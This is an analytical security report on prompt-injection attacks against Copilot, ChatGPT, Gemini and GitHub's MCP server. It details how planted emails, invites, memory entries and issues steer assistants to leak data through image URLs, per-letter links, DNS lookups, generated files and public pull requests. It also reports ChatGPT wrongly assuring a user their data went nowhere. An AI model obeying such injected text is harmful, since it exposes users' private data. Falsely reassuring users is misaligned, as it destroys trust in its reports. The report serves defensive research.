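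Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and fixed it on its own servers at about that time. It rated the flaw "critical" under its own system but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* attributes the difference to the NVD's assessment that the flaw needed no action from the user. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes that the scores differ, having found 6.5 in both Microsoft's and the NVD's records.

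The CVSS formula supports Expert Insights' explanation of how two scores could arise. For a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet and that exposes data without altering it, the formula gives 7.5 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 6.5 if they do. The attack requires a click, so 6.5 is the better-founded score. The NVD may have corrected its entry between the reports. TechRadar rates the flaw "10/10 critical", which matches none of the other scores and may come from reading the word "critical" as a number.

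None of these scores is a good guide to how valuable the stolen data would be. A one-point difference for requiring a single click also seems small compared with the practical difference between SearchLeak and EchoLeak, since a cautious employee might ignore a strange link but can't guard against an email that never needs opening.

Varonis had already used a link of this kind against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. In that attack, called Reprompt, one click exposed the user's name, location and details of events from their chat history. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the attack kept running after the user closed the chat. Microsoft learned of the vulnerability in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026.

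CoSnitch, which Varonis reported to Microsoft in December 2025, also began with a link and could reach Gmail, Drive and Calendar if the user had connected them. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers worked out the attack partly from Copilot's explanations of why it was refusing them. Microsoft has since patched the vulnerability, CVE-2026-24301, which has a severity score of 8.8.

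### ReLeak: three ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs, renamed Cato AI Labs, went back to studying Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reported three more zero-click attacks on it. As with EchoLeak, an outside email carrying instructions got past Microsoft's injection filter, and Copilot came across it while handling an employee's normal request. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the instructions then made Copilot retrieve confidential information that the employee could access and send it to an external server.

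The three attacks differ in how they send the data out. In the first, Copilot puts the data into an image's address and Bing fetches the image, much as in SearchLeak.

The second uses Copilot's ability to create files. Copilot writes a document containing a link with the stolen data in its address, and the document goes into the company's OneDrive or SharePoint storage. Microsoft's systems open the link when they process stored files in the background. Nobody has to look at the document, and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the request can go out after the chat has ended. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

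In the third, Copilot runs Python code, which it can write and execute for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. The code runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to limit what it can access. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft's documentation stated that this sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic. The researchers nevertheless had code in the sandbox send confidential data directly to an outside server.

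The table sets these beside the two earlier attacks on the business product.

| Attack | Entry | Data reached | Outbound channel | User action | Repair date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outside email | Whatever is in Copilot's context window | Image request relayed by Teams | A question that retrieves the email | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | Mail, calendar and files open to the user | Image request relayed by Bing | One click | Early June 2026 |
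| ReLeak (image) | Outside email | Mail and files open to the user | Image request relayed by Bing | A normal request to Copilot | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak (document) | Outside email | Mail and files open to the user | Link in a generated file, opened by Microsoft's background systems | A normal request to Copilot | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak (code) | Outside email | Mail and files open to the user | Program sending data from the sandbox | A normal request to Copilot | 17 September 2026 |

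The document and code attacks send data without using the victim's browser. A content security policy instructs a browser, so even a flawless one would not have stopped either attack. Each of the three attacks works alone, so closing one channel would have left an attacker with two others. The researchers did not demonstrate all three running together.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Depending on when it reported each one, Microsoft took four to seven weeks to address the code sandbox flaw and about three months or slightly more to address the image route. Microsoft has published details only of the sandbox flaw, CVE-2026-78501, which it scored 8.6 for severity. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 (the image route) and CVE-2026-124132 (the document route) were reserved but had no public records, so outsiders could not compare their official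 severity with EchoLeak's 9.3.

### Has Microsoft made too little progress?

Cato's researchers concluded from ReLeak that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, including tools for protecting and testing AI agents, and customers have less reason to buy them if they believe Microsoft has the problem under control. Its conclusion is therefore worth checking against the evidence, which other researchers have added to since 2025.

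Microsoft protects Copilot with several layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral list a filter for injected instructions, the removal of outside links from answers, and the content security policy. The documented isolation of the code sandbox adds another. No layer has to be perfect, because an attack must get through all of them. The published attacks partly support this reasoning. Aim Labs had to defeat the filter, the link removal and the content security policy to make EchoLeak work without a click. Varonis says that SearchLeak needed all three of the weaknesses it exploited. Microsoft has closed every route that the researchers reported.

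Layers multiply their protection, however, only if they fail at random and independently of one another. If three such layers each let through one attempt in ten, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. By contrast, once Aim Labs had found the Teams relay, it was available on every attempt until Microsoft closed it. A way of writing links that the link removal doesn't recognise is just as reusable. Once an attacker has found a way past each layer, success depends mostly on whether Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions.

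Finding the solutions may also be getting easier, since attackers could use AI agents to generate malicious prompts and test them against Copilot, as Infosecurity Magazine reports Cato did.

The repeated use of Bing is the best evidence for Cato's verdict. In June 2026 Varonis described how Bing could relay stolen data past the image policy, and it advised security teams to review every permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by others. Within about ten weeks of the SearchLeak fix, Cato had reported another attack that got data out through Bing. The two attacks may have used different features of Bing, and Microsoft may have closed the first route completely. Even so, a general review of the permitted sites after EchoLeak, which used Teams as its relay, should have checked whether any other site on the list could do the same.

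Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by an independent researcher who found another Copilot flaw, supports this criticism. The researcher examined the lists of permitted sites on several Copilot pages and concluded that the lists did not appear tightly controlled and were "unlikely to be a reliable mitigation" for data theft.

The Next Web draws a similar lesson from EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak, but it oversimplifies their history. It describes them as three disclosures in six months, each bypassing protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. The disclosures span a year, and Reprompt affected a different product from the other two. SearchLeak was also delivered through a link, which fixes to email handling would not be expected to cover.

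A list of successful attacks is a poor measure of progress because it leaves out the attempts that Microsoft's newer defences stopped. Researchers may also be looking harder than they did in 2025. Copilot has changed as well. Two of ReLeak's three channels depend on creating files and running code, so even a complete defence of the early 2025 chat page would not have covered them. Cato's researchers acknowledge that Microsoft's defences have evolved, but complain that the product's new abilities give the old weakness "more ways out".

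They are right that more than a year after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, an email from a stranger could still direct Copilot to confidential material and get it out of the company. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that Copilot was as easy to attack in 2026 as in 2025, because nobody has published comparable success rates for the two dates.

None of these attacks is known to have harmed a customer. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, and said it had no evidence that SearchLeak was used maliciously. For ReLeak, Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers. That is a weaker assurance, because Microsoft runs the servers and is much better placed to find a suspicious request from Teams, Bing or the code sandbox. A customer checking independently would have to look for an ordinary-looking email, an answer with a missing picture and some traffic between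 Microsoft's own services.

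## ChatGPT with a connected mailbox: ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In most of the Copilot attacks, the assistant was answering a single question. Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends 5 to 30 minutes on a request. It plans, searches, reads the results and searches again, then returns a long report with its sources. A user who has connected Gmail can have it search both their mailbox and the web in the same request.

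In June 2025 the security firm Radware told OpenAI that one email from a stranger could make Deep Research collect personal details from elsewhere in the inbox and send them to an outside server. Radware named the attack ShadowLeak.

### Following a lead or obeying an instruction

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, describes the model as "pivoting as needed in reaction to information it encounters". Suppose a user asks for a report on the Harbour Street lease. Deep Research finds an email from the letting agent saying that a surveyor sent his comments separately and that the council has published a planning notice. As a good researcher would, it then searches the mailbox for the surveyor's message and opens the council's website, although the user asked for neither.

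Deep Research then reads the stranger's email, which claims that anyone reporting on the lease must first check the tenant's details on a certain web page. This instruction comes from an outsider but looks much like the two useful leads. Deep Research can't ignore every suggestion in an email, because it would be no better than a single search if what it read didn't influence what it did next. It has to work out which suggestions serve the user's purpose.

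The length of a Deep Research task also helps the attacker. The EchoLeak email could extract only what Copilot had already retrieved, but an instruction that Deep Research reads early can trigger new searches, and a later step can use the results. The user is probably doing something else while the task runs.

OpenAI had foreseen this sort of theft. Its system card describes a user who includes an API key in a coding question, and an attacker who gets the model to make a web request containing the key. OpenAI said it had trained the model to resist injections and did not allow Deep Research to "navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs", so the model could not put the key in a URL.

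The attack success rates in OpenAI's text-only injection tests work out at 30 successes in 986 attempts before it added its protections and 1 in 985 afterwards. But every attack in the tests tried to change the final answer, for instance by making it say "hacked" or recommend a website, and none tried to send private data anywhere. OpenAI warned that some real attacks would be more advanced than those in its tests.

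### ShadowLeak

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a demonstration in which the attacker sends an email that appears to be about a company restructuring. The email contains instructions that the recipient can't see because they are in tiny or white-on-white text. The inbox also holds a genuine message from the HR department that includes an employee's name and home address.

The user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee process. Deep Research reads both messages, takes the name and address from the genuine email, adds them to a URL from the attacker's email, and opens that URL. The attacker reads the details in the server's log. The user never has to open the attacker's email, and Deep Research doesn't ask for approval before contacting the server.

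The attacker's instruction and the private data were in separate emails, and only Deep Research combined them, so a filter checking the attacker's email for private data would have found none.

Deep Research refused Radware's first attempts, and at one stage it treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware found it fairly easy to make the task look legitimate but much harder to get the agent to open the address. The final version of its attack worked in 100% of repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran.

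This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that Deep Research could not construct arbitrary addresses. Radware observed restrictions that blocked some requests and let similar ones through, but found no fixed list of permitted sites like the one ChatGPT used for images in its answers. The protection OpenAI described may not have covered this tool, or it may have depended partly on the model's judgement. Neither company has explained the discrepancy.

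### Why the victim's company could not see the leak

In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers. In the Slack demonstration and in EchoLeak, the victim's own browser sent the first such request, so a company that records its employees' web traffic could have found it later.

Suppose the victim's employer inspects all traffic leaving its office network. It sees a laptop exchanging messages with ChatGPT, which it allows. OpenAI's servers fetch the emails from Google's servers and then contact the attacker's, and neither connection passes through the laptop or the office network. Radware lists web gateways, monitoring software on employees' devices and browser security policies among the defences this route avoids.

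The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes a report in which Radware's researchers call such attacks "nearly impossible to detect" for a business customer. To detect one, the customer would need a log from OpenAI of every page the agent opened. Even then, one visit to a plausible-looking site would be easy to miss among the dozens a research task can involve.

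Radware recommends stripping hidden text out of emails before an agent reads them, but concedes this has limited value. It prefers continuous monitoring that compares an agent's actions with the user's original goal. This monitoring would face the problem in the Harbour Street example, since an agent's task often involves opening unexpected pages. Radware was recruiting testers for a product to protect AI agents when it gave this advice.

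Deep Research could also read Google Drive, Outlook, Teams, GitHub and other services. Radware argues that the same attack would work through any of them, which seems likely, but it demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

### The first repair, and two success rates

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025 through the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware made the attack public on 18 September. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the report to The Record and said the company welcomed such research. Radware had not seen anyone use the attack against a real victim.

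OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of Radware's email but gives a different success rate, 50% in testing with the same user request that Radware used. OpenAI doesn't say who ran the tests, how many there were or which version of Deep Research they used. Radware had several versions of the email, so both figures may be accurate. Even at 50%, an attacker who emailed three employees would have an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

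OpenAI argues that the strongest injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts. ShadowLeak's email, for example, presented the theft as a routine administrative check. To catch such an email, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI concludes that designers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

It also says that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. *The Framing Gap* (2026) offers some independent support. It reports no leaks in 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product in August 2026, although the model tested outside the product leaked in up to 100% of trials.

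### ZombieAgent: choosing among fixed links

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address only exactly as it had received it, so it seemed that an attacker could no longer make it send out a stolen name as part of an address.

On 26 September 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI had closed the ShadowLeak report, Radware sent the company another. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which the hostile email supplies a set of ready-made URLs, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spells out the stolen text by opening the matching URLs in order. It never alters a URL, but the attacker can see from their server which ones it opened. The attack worked in ordinary ChatGPT conversations whenever the user asked for something involving Gmail.

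The information the server receives can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely options carries log2(N) bits, the power to which 2 must be raised to give N. Radware's set had 37 options: 26 letters, 10 digits and a space. If all are equally likely, each choice carries log2(37), or about 5.2, bits.

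Each further choice adds at most another 5.2 bits, so six choices allow 37⁶, or about 2.6 billion, different messages. Ordinary text carries somewhat less information per character because some letters are more common than others.

A smaller set of addresses slows the leak but does not stop it. The table shows the fewest choices of address needed to convey a six-digit login code, which has a million possible values.

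| Fixed addresses available | Most information per choice | Choices needed for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 6 |
| 37 | 5.2 bits | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 2 |

Even a single URL can leak one bit of information to an attacker, such as whether a company is planning redundancies, if the assistant opens it only when the answer is yes.

OpenAI's rule checked whether the address ChatGPT opened matched one it had received. In ZombieAgent, they always matched. Limiting the length of addresses or banning suspicious words in them would have done no better, because the information was conveyed by which address ChatGPT chose. A rule that inspects each request separately cannot detect this. An effective rule would have to consider what influenced the choice and whether the site receiving the request should have that information.

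But that principle, applied strictly, would forbid a lot of useful work. If an assistant reads about a trip to Lisbon in the user's mail and then opens a page of Lisbon hotels, the hotel site's operator learns something about the user's plans. A practical rule has to allow some leakage of this kind while preventing an attacker from collecting the user's data one character at a time.

### An old idea, and a similar flaw in Claude

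The central idea of ZombieAgent was more than two years old, although Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* calls the technique new. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog, described in 2023 how to use one web address per letter. He had also reported data theft through web addresses to OpenAI early that year, and OpenAI added its first protection in December.

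Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent on 30 September 2025. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026. Neither Radware nor Infosecurity Magazine says what the fix changed. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found it on the public web, and otherwise asks the user first. Rehberger considers this a significant improvement, but notes that any large website probably has enough indexed pages to represent each letter of the alphabet. He suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, though he says this would still allow limited leaks.

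The researcher Ayush Paul later found a similar gap in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. According to a July 2026 entry in Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Because of the last rule, a hostile site could offer new links on each page, and the sequence of links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it removed Claude's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched.

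Radware also used ZombieAgent to show how an attack could spread. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and leaked them to the attacker's server, which sent the same hostile email to each address. These emails came from the attacker, not the victim's account, so the recipients' mail filters could have stopped them.

### Making one injection last

An injected email normally affects only the conversations in which ChatGPT retrieves it. But ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, saves details about the user and draws on them in later chats. If an attacker can get an instruction saved to memory, ChatGPT will read it again in new conversations unrelated to the email.

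Rehberger had already demonstrated this in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how untrusted content planted an instruction in memory, after which ChatGPT's Mac app leaked everything the user typed and every reply, including in later chats. OpenAI released a fix for the app. Attackers may also want the saved memories themselves. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports another flaw that exposed both memories and past conversations. Rehberger had disclosed it to OpenAI in October 2024.

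By the time Radware studied ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI had added two restrictions. A chat that had used a connector could no longer use memory, which kept a hostile email from writing to it. ChatGPT also did not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory.

Radware found that the first barrier stopped ChatGPT from using a connector and then memory, but still let it use memory and then a connector. The attack therefore began with a file that the victim shared with ChatGPT. The file planted an instruction in memory to read the attacker's email whenever the victim wrote a message. The second barrier did not apply to the addresses because they were in the email. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the theft before answering each message. Another planted instruction made it save any sensitive information the victim mentioned, which gave the attacker more to steal later.

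The victim had to share the file only once. Deleting the file or starting a new chat would not have helped, because the instruction was now in memory. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. This kind of attack doesn't require sending data out, so restrictions on web addresses can't prevent it.

### A hidden path out of the code environment

Like Copilot, ChatGPT runs the code it writes in a sandbox, which OpenAI designed to have no internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published on 30 March, describes a way to get data out of the sandbox.

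OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from this environment but left the domain name system (DNS) working. Computers use DNS to turn a site's name into a numerical address. A lookup can pass through several servers before it reaches one controlled by the name's owner, who sees the exact name requested. A program can therefore send out data inside the names it looks up, without connecting to a website. Replies travel back along the same path, so Check Point could also run its own commands inside the environment.

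ShadowLeak began with an email from a stranger, but this attack required the user to paste the attacker's prompt into ChatGPT, perhaps after finding it on a list of productivity tips, or to open a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) that the attacker had built. As in SearchLeak, the pasted prompt reached the model as the user's own request.

Check Point built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms, and the GPT replied with a medical assessment. Check Point's server received the patient's name and the assessment. ChatGPT had already reduced the laboratory report to the conclusion an attacker would want, which was short enough to send through a series of DNS lookups.

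ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a GPT sends data to another service, but in this case it did not. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. Check Point attributes this to the model's assumption that the code environment could not send data out. Users therefore can't rely on an assistant's assurance that their data is safe.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously, while Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* says it is unknown whether anyone did. Both can be true, since the lookups were sent from OpenAI's systems and would not have appeared in a customer's own network logs.

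## Gemini calendars and GitHub repositories: copying data to where the attacker can read it

Almost all the thefts described so far ended with a request to a server the attacker controlled, which is why Microsoft and OpenAI put so much work into restricting web addresses. But an attacker doesn't need a server if the assistant can write the data into a record the attacker is allowed to read. Office software has many such records, because people use it to share calendars, documents and comments.

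### Private meetings in a new event

In January 2026, the firm Miggo Security reported that a meeting invitation could make Gemini, Google's assistant, copy a user's private appointments into an event visible to the attacker. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains that Gemini can read the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of calendar events to answer questions about the user's schedule. The sender of an invitation writes its description, so a user's calendar can contain text written by other people.

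In a hypothetical case, Priya works at a company where colleagues can see each other's calendars. She has a job interview on Thursday and has marked it private, so colleagues see only that she is busy. One of them sends her an invitation with instructions for Gemini in the description. Nothing happens until Priya asks Gemini what she has on Thursday. Gemini then reads the invitation along with the day's events, creates a new event whose description summarises her meetings, and gives her a harmless answer. The new event isn't marked private, so the colleague can open it and read about the interview.

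Miggo's demonstration followed this pattern. According to The Hacker News, Miggo said the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote "some". The difference matters because the attacker gets nothing if they can't see the event. A colleague could probably see it in a company with open calendars, but a stranger could normally see it only if they were a guest at the event or the company shared its calendars publicly.

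The Hacker News describes the attack as circumventing Google Calendar's privacy controls. In Priya's case, those controls would still have hidden the original appointment from her colleague. But the privacy setting applied only to that appointment, so it didn't carry over when Gemini copied its details into a new event.

The instructions were also hard to recognise as an attack. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Miggo called them "plausible as a user request". People often ask an assistant to summarise a day's meetings or add an event, so a filter for suspicious phrases would find little. A filter for suspicious web addresses wouldn't help either, because the attack didn't need one. An event description can also hold more text than a web address, enough for a summary of a whole day.

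### Earlier experiments with invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) had already planted instructions in Google Calendar. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, they tested attacks on Gemini's website, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts, and assumed the attacker knew the victim's email address and could send an email, an invitation or a shared file. In most experiments, they put the instructions in an invitation's title, and Gemini read them when the user asked about upcoming events.

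A stranger's invitation does not always reach the calendar, because users can have Google Calendar add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once they have responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. They also note that the attacker may be a spouse, boss or colleague, whom the calendar would accept as a known sender.

Gemini had some protection against instructions spreading from the calendar to other tools. A main model plans the work and calls on separate agents for the calendar, smart-home devices and phone functions. Only the main model can start an agent, and each agent has its own context. But the calendar agent has to report its results to the main model, and these included the title of the hostile invitation. The title contained instructions to wait until the user typed "thanks" or a similar everyday reply. When the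 user thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the main model followed the instructions and started another agent to carry them out.

In this way the researchers opened the windows of an apartment, switched on a boiler and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. They also stole data. In one experiment, one invitation made Gemini put the titles of the day's events into a web address, and another made it open that address when the user said thanks. This sent six meeting titles to a site that logged the request. In another experiment, an email's subject line made Gemini leak the subject of a different email.

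These two thefts sent private text out in a web address, as many of the earlier cases did. Miggo's attack also used an invitation and a question about the user's schedule, but it got the data out through a calendar event instead of a browser request.

The paper lists fourteen attacks but describes no separate experiment for three of them. It presents phishing as an extension of its spam experiment, relies on an earlier researcher's work for disinformation, and describes a self-spreading email worm as something attackers could build. Brodt and colleagues, who analyse the Zoom attack, add that the planted instructions may not take effect when the user asks about the calendar.

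### How likely is "very likely"?

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each attack with a method adapted from a security standard for cars. They scored six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and took the average as the likelihood. The table shows the scores for a typical attack under the paper's definitions, and the scores the researchers expected if Google adopted their proposed defences.

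| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (details of the defences) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
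| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", which refers to how easily someone could attempt an attack, not how often it would succeed. The researchers combined likelihood with severity to rate the theft of emails a "critical" risk and the theft of meeting details a "very high" one. They report that 73% of the threats were at least "high", although the paper lists ten out of fourteen, or 71%.

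The second column puts the attacks just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and change the remaining risk of email theft from "medium" to "high". The researchers estimated these scores without testing the defences. Miggo succeeded with ordinary language, which gives some reason to doubt that attackers would soon need a doctorate and months of preparation. Its finding doesn't directly refute the estimate, because Google chose its own mixture of defences.

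### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported their work to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop its defences. In its response, printed in the paper, Google says that Gemini now asks for approval in more cases before risky operations on a user's data in Workspace (Google's office services, including Gmail and Calendar), between applications or on devices. Google also improved its detection of unsafe links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It reran the researchers' original prompts, along with many variations, to check the results.

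Google (2025) also says that Gemini notifies users when one of these defences stops an attack. If Gemini finds malicious instructions while summarising a file, for example, the user sees a warning that links to an explanation.

The researchers ran the attacks against the live product, so Google understated their work when it called the attacks "theoretical" in its response. In the same response, Google thanked them for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

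Miggo publicly reported its attack about seven months after Google published that description. Link detection could not have helped, because the attack used no link. The approval step should have been more useful, since writing private appointments into a new event is an operation on Workspace data. Yet Miggo said the attacker could read the data without the user "ever taking any action". Google may not have counted creating an event as risky, or the approval step may have failed. Asking for approval every time would be a nuisance, since adding events is one of the main reasons to connect an assistant to a calendar.

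SecurityWeek reports that Google confirmed Miggo's finding and fixed the flaw, but does not say how. In both cases Google accepted that Gemini needed fixing and did not blame users' settings. Users can still choose whose invitations their calendar accepts, but a stricter setting would not block invitations from a colleague the calendar already recognises.

### A public issue and private repositories

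Software developers have a similar problem on GitHub, which stores projects in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository, and anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an "issue" there to report a bug or request a feature. Only people with permission can read a private repository. A "pull request" proposes a change to a repository's files, and anyone can see the pull requests on a public repository.

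GitHub's MCP server lets an assistant read and write all of these for its user. On 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an attacker could use a public issue to expose private repositories through that connection. Invariant Labs, a Zurich firm, set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones, then connected it to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant, running the then-new Claude 4 Opus model.

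The attacker opened an issue on the game's repository. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the text, which presents the request as a way to bring the author more recognition. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, Claude followed the instructions in this one. It read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the game's repository, where anyone could read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

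DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* calls the example contrived, and the issue did include an assurance to Claude that the author didn't care about privacy. A more cautious model might have stopped at that assurance. But Invariant Labs chose a recent model with extensive safety training partly to show that such training was not enough, and it reports that many off-the-shelf injection detectors also miss the attack. The demonstration can't show how later models would respond to the same issue.

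### Permission for every step

Claude never exceeded the user's permissions. It connects to GitHub with a token, a credential that lets a program act for an account within certain limits, and GitHub checks each action against those limits.

| Claude's action | Why GitHub allowed it |
|---|---|
| Read the issues on the game's repository | The repository is public |
| Read files in the private repositories | The user can read them, and the token covers them |
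| Open a pull request on the game's repository | The user can write to it, and so can the token |

The assistant could reach the private material because it worked through the user's account. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack did not exploit a bug in the server. DevClass makes the same point with the phrase "working as designed".

The checks cover whether the account may read or write in a particular place, but not whether text from a private repository may appear in a public one. GitHub couldn't simply forbid that, because developers do it whenever they release code they first wrote in private. The user was also entitled to publish their own salary, but hadn't asked Claude to. The token records what the user may do but not what they want done, so Claude became a confused deputy with valid permission for every step.

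A broad token could expose far more than the task requires. The user in the demonstration wanted help with the issues on one public repository. Suppose a developer has 3 public repositories and 14 private ones, and gives an assistant one token for all 17. A stranger can then use an issue on any public repository to direct the assistant to any private one, which makes 3 × 14 = 42 routes. Each new private repository adds three more, even if the developer never uses the assistant on it. A token limited to the public repositories would leave no such routes.

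Flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* therefore dismisses the "vulnerability" as a configuration mistake. GitHub has offered tokens limited to chosen repositories for years, and using one would leave the "attack surface eliminated". That is true of the demonstration, where a token for the game's repository alone would have stopped Claude from reading the private files, but it is not true in general. A developer who wants help moving code from a private repository to a public one has to give the assistant access to both, and an issue on the public one could then expose the private one.

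Invariant Labs agrees that an assistant should have access only to the repositories it needs, but finds ordinary token permissions too rigid. It suggests a rule that limits each session to one repository, and sells software that can enforce it. This rule would also hinder developers who move code between repositories. Both sides want to keep private repositories out of sessions that read strangers' text, and disagree mainly about whether users should be responsible for doing this.

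### Who could write, read and approve

In both cases the assistant copied private data into a record on a legitimate service, but the cases differed in who could read the record and what chance the user had to intervene.

| | Gemini calendar (Miggo) | GitHub (Invariant Labs) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can plant instructions | Someone whose invitation reaches the user's calendar | Anyone who can open an issue on the public repository |
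| What the assistant can read | The user's calendar, including private events | Every repository the token covers |
| Where it writes the data | A new calendar event | A pull request on the public repository |
| Who can read the result | People who can see that event, including the attacker in many companies | Anyone |
| Approval | None reported | Claude Desktop asked before each tool call unless the user had chosen "Always Allow" |

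As with ShadowLeak, a company monitoring its network would have seen only traffic to services it presumably allows. But both attacks leave a record that the victim can find. Someone might notice an unfamiliar event in their calendar, and a developer would very likely notice a pull request on their project. By then the attacker may have read the copied data, and anyone else may have read the data posted on GitHub.

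In Claude Desktop, the user at least had a chance to stop the theft, because the default setting required approval for each tool call. This matches the MCP specification's position that people should be able to approve an assistant's actions. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass adds that even users who get every prompt are protected only if they read the details. A prompt to open a pull request would look normal to a developer who had asked for help with a project, and the salary would be somewhere in the proposed text.

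The security firm Praetorian, which researched assistants with restricted chat windows, concludes more broadly that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to is a "potential exfiltration channel" (quoted in The Hacker News). To steal data this way, the attacker must also be able to read the record. Many business systems make this possible. For example, a customer can usually read the replies to their own support ticket, and a supplier may be able to read comments on a shared order.

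### What GitHub changed and what it left to users

Invariant Labs said GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching its server, because the fault lay in how the whole system combined trusted and untrusted material. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Arora found no public reply from GitHub to Invariant Labs' report. GitHub has since added several protections against parts of the attack.

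On 13 August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted version of the server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. The server blocks a call that contains one, though users can usually override the block. This protects credentials, often the most damaging thing a repository can leak, but would not have caught the salary or the plan to move. GitHub said the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks" and advised users to give tokens as few permissions as possible.

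On 10 December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would remove invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. Invariant Labs' issue used ordinary visible sentences, so this filter would not have changed it.

GitHub introduced an optional setting called Lockdown mode on the same day. In public repositories, it hides text written by people without "push access", the right to change the repository's files. It would have kept the attacker's issue away from Claude, but it would also have hidden every bug report written by ordinary players of the game, and the user had asked Claude to look at the issues. DevClass had called an early proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" for this reason. GitHub's guide for automated workflows lists sorting incoming issues among the tasks for which developers can turn the mode off if they have other safety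 controls.

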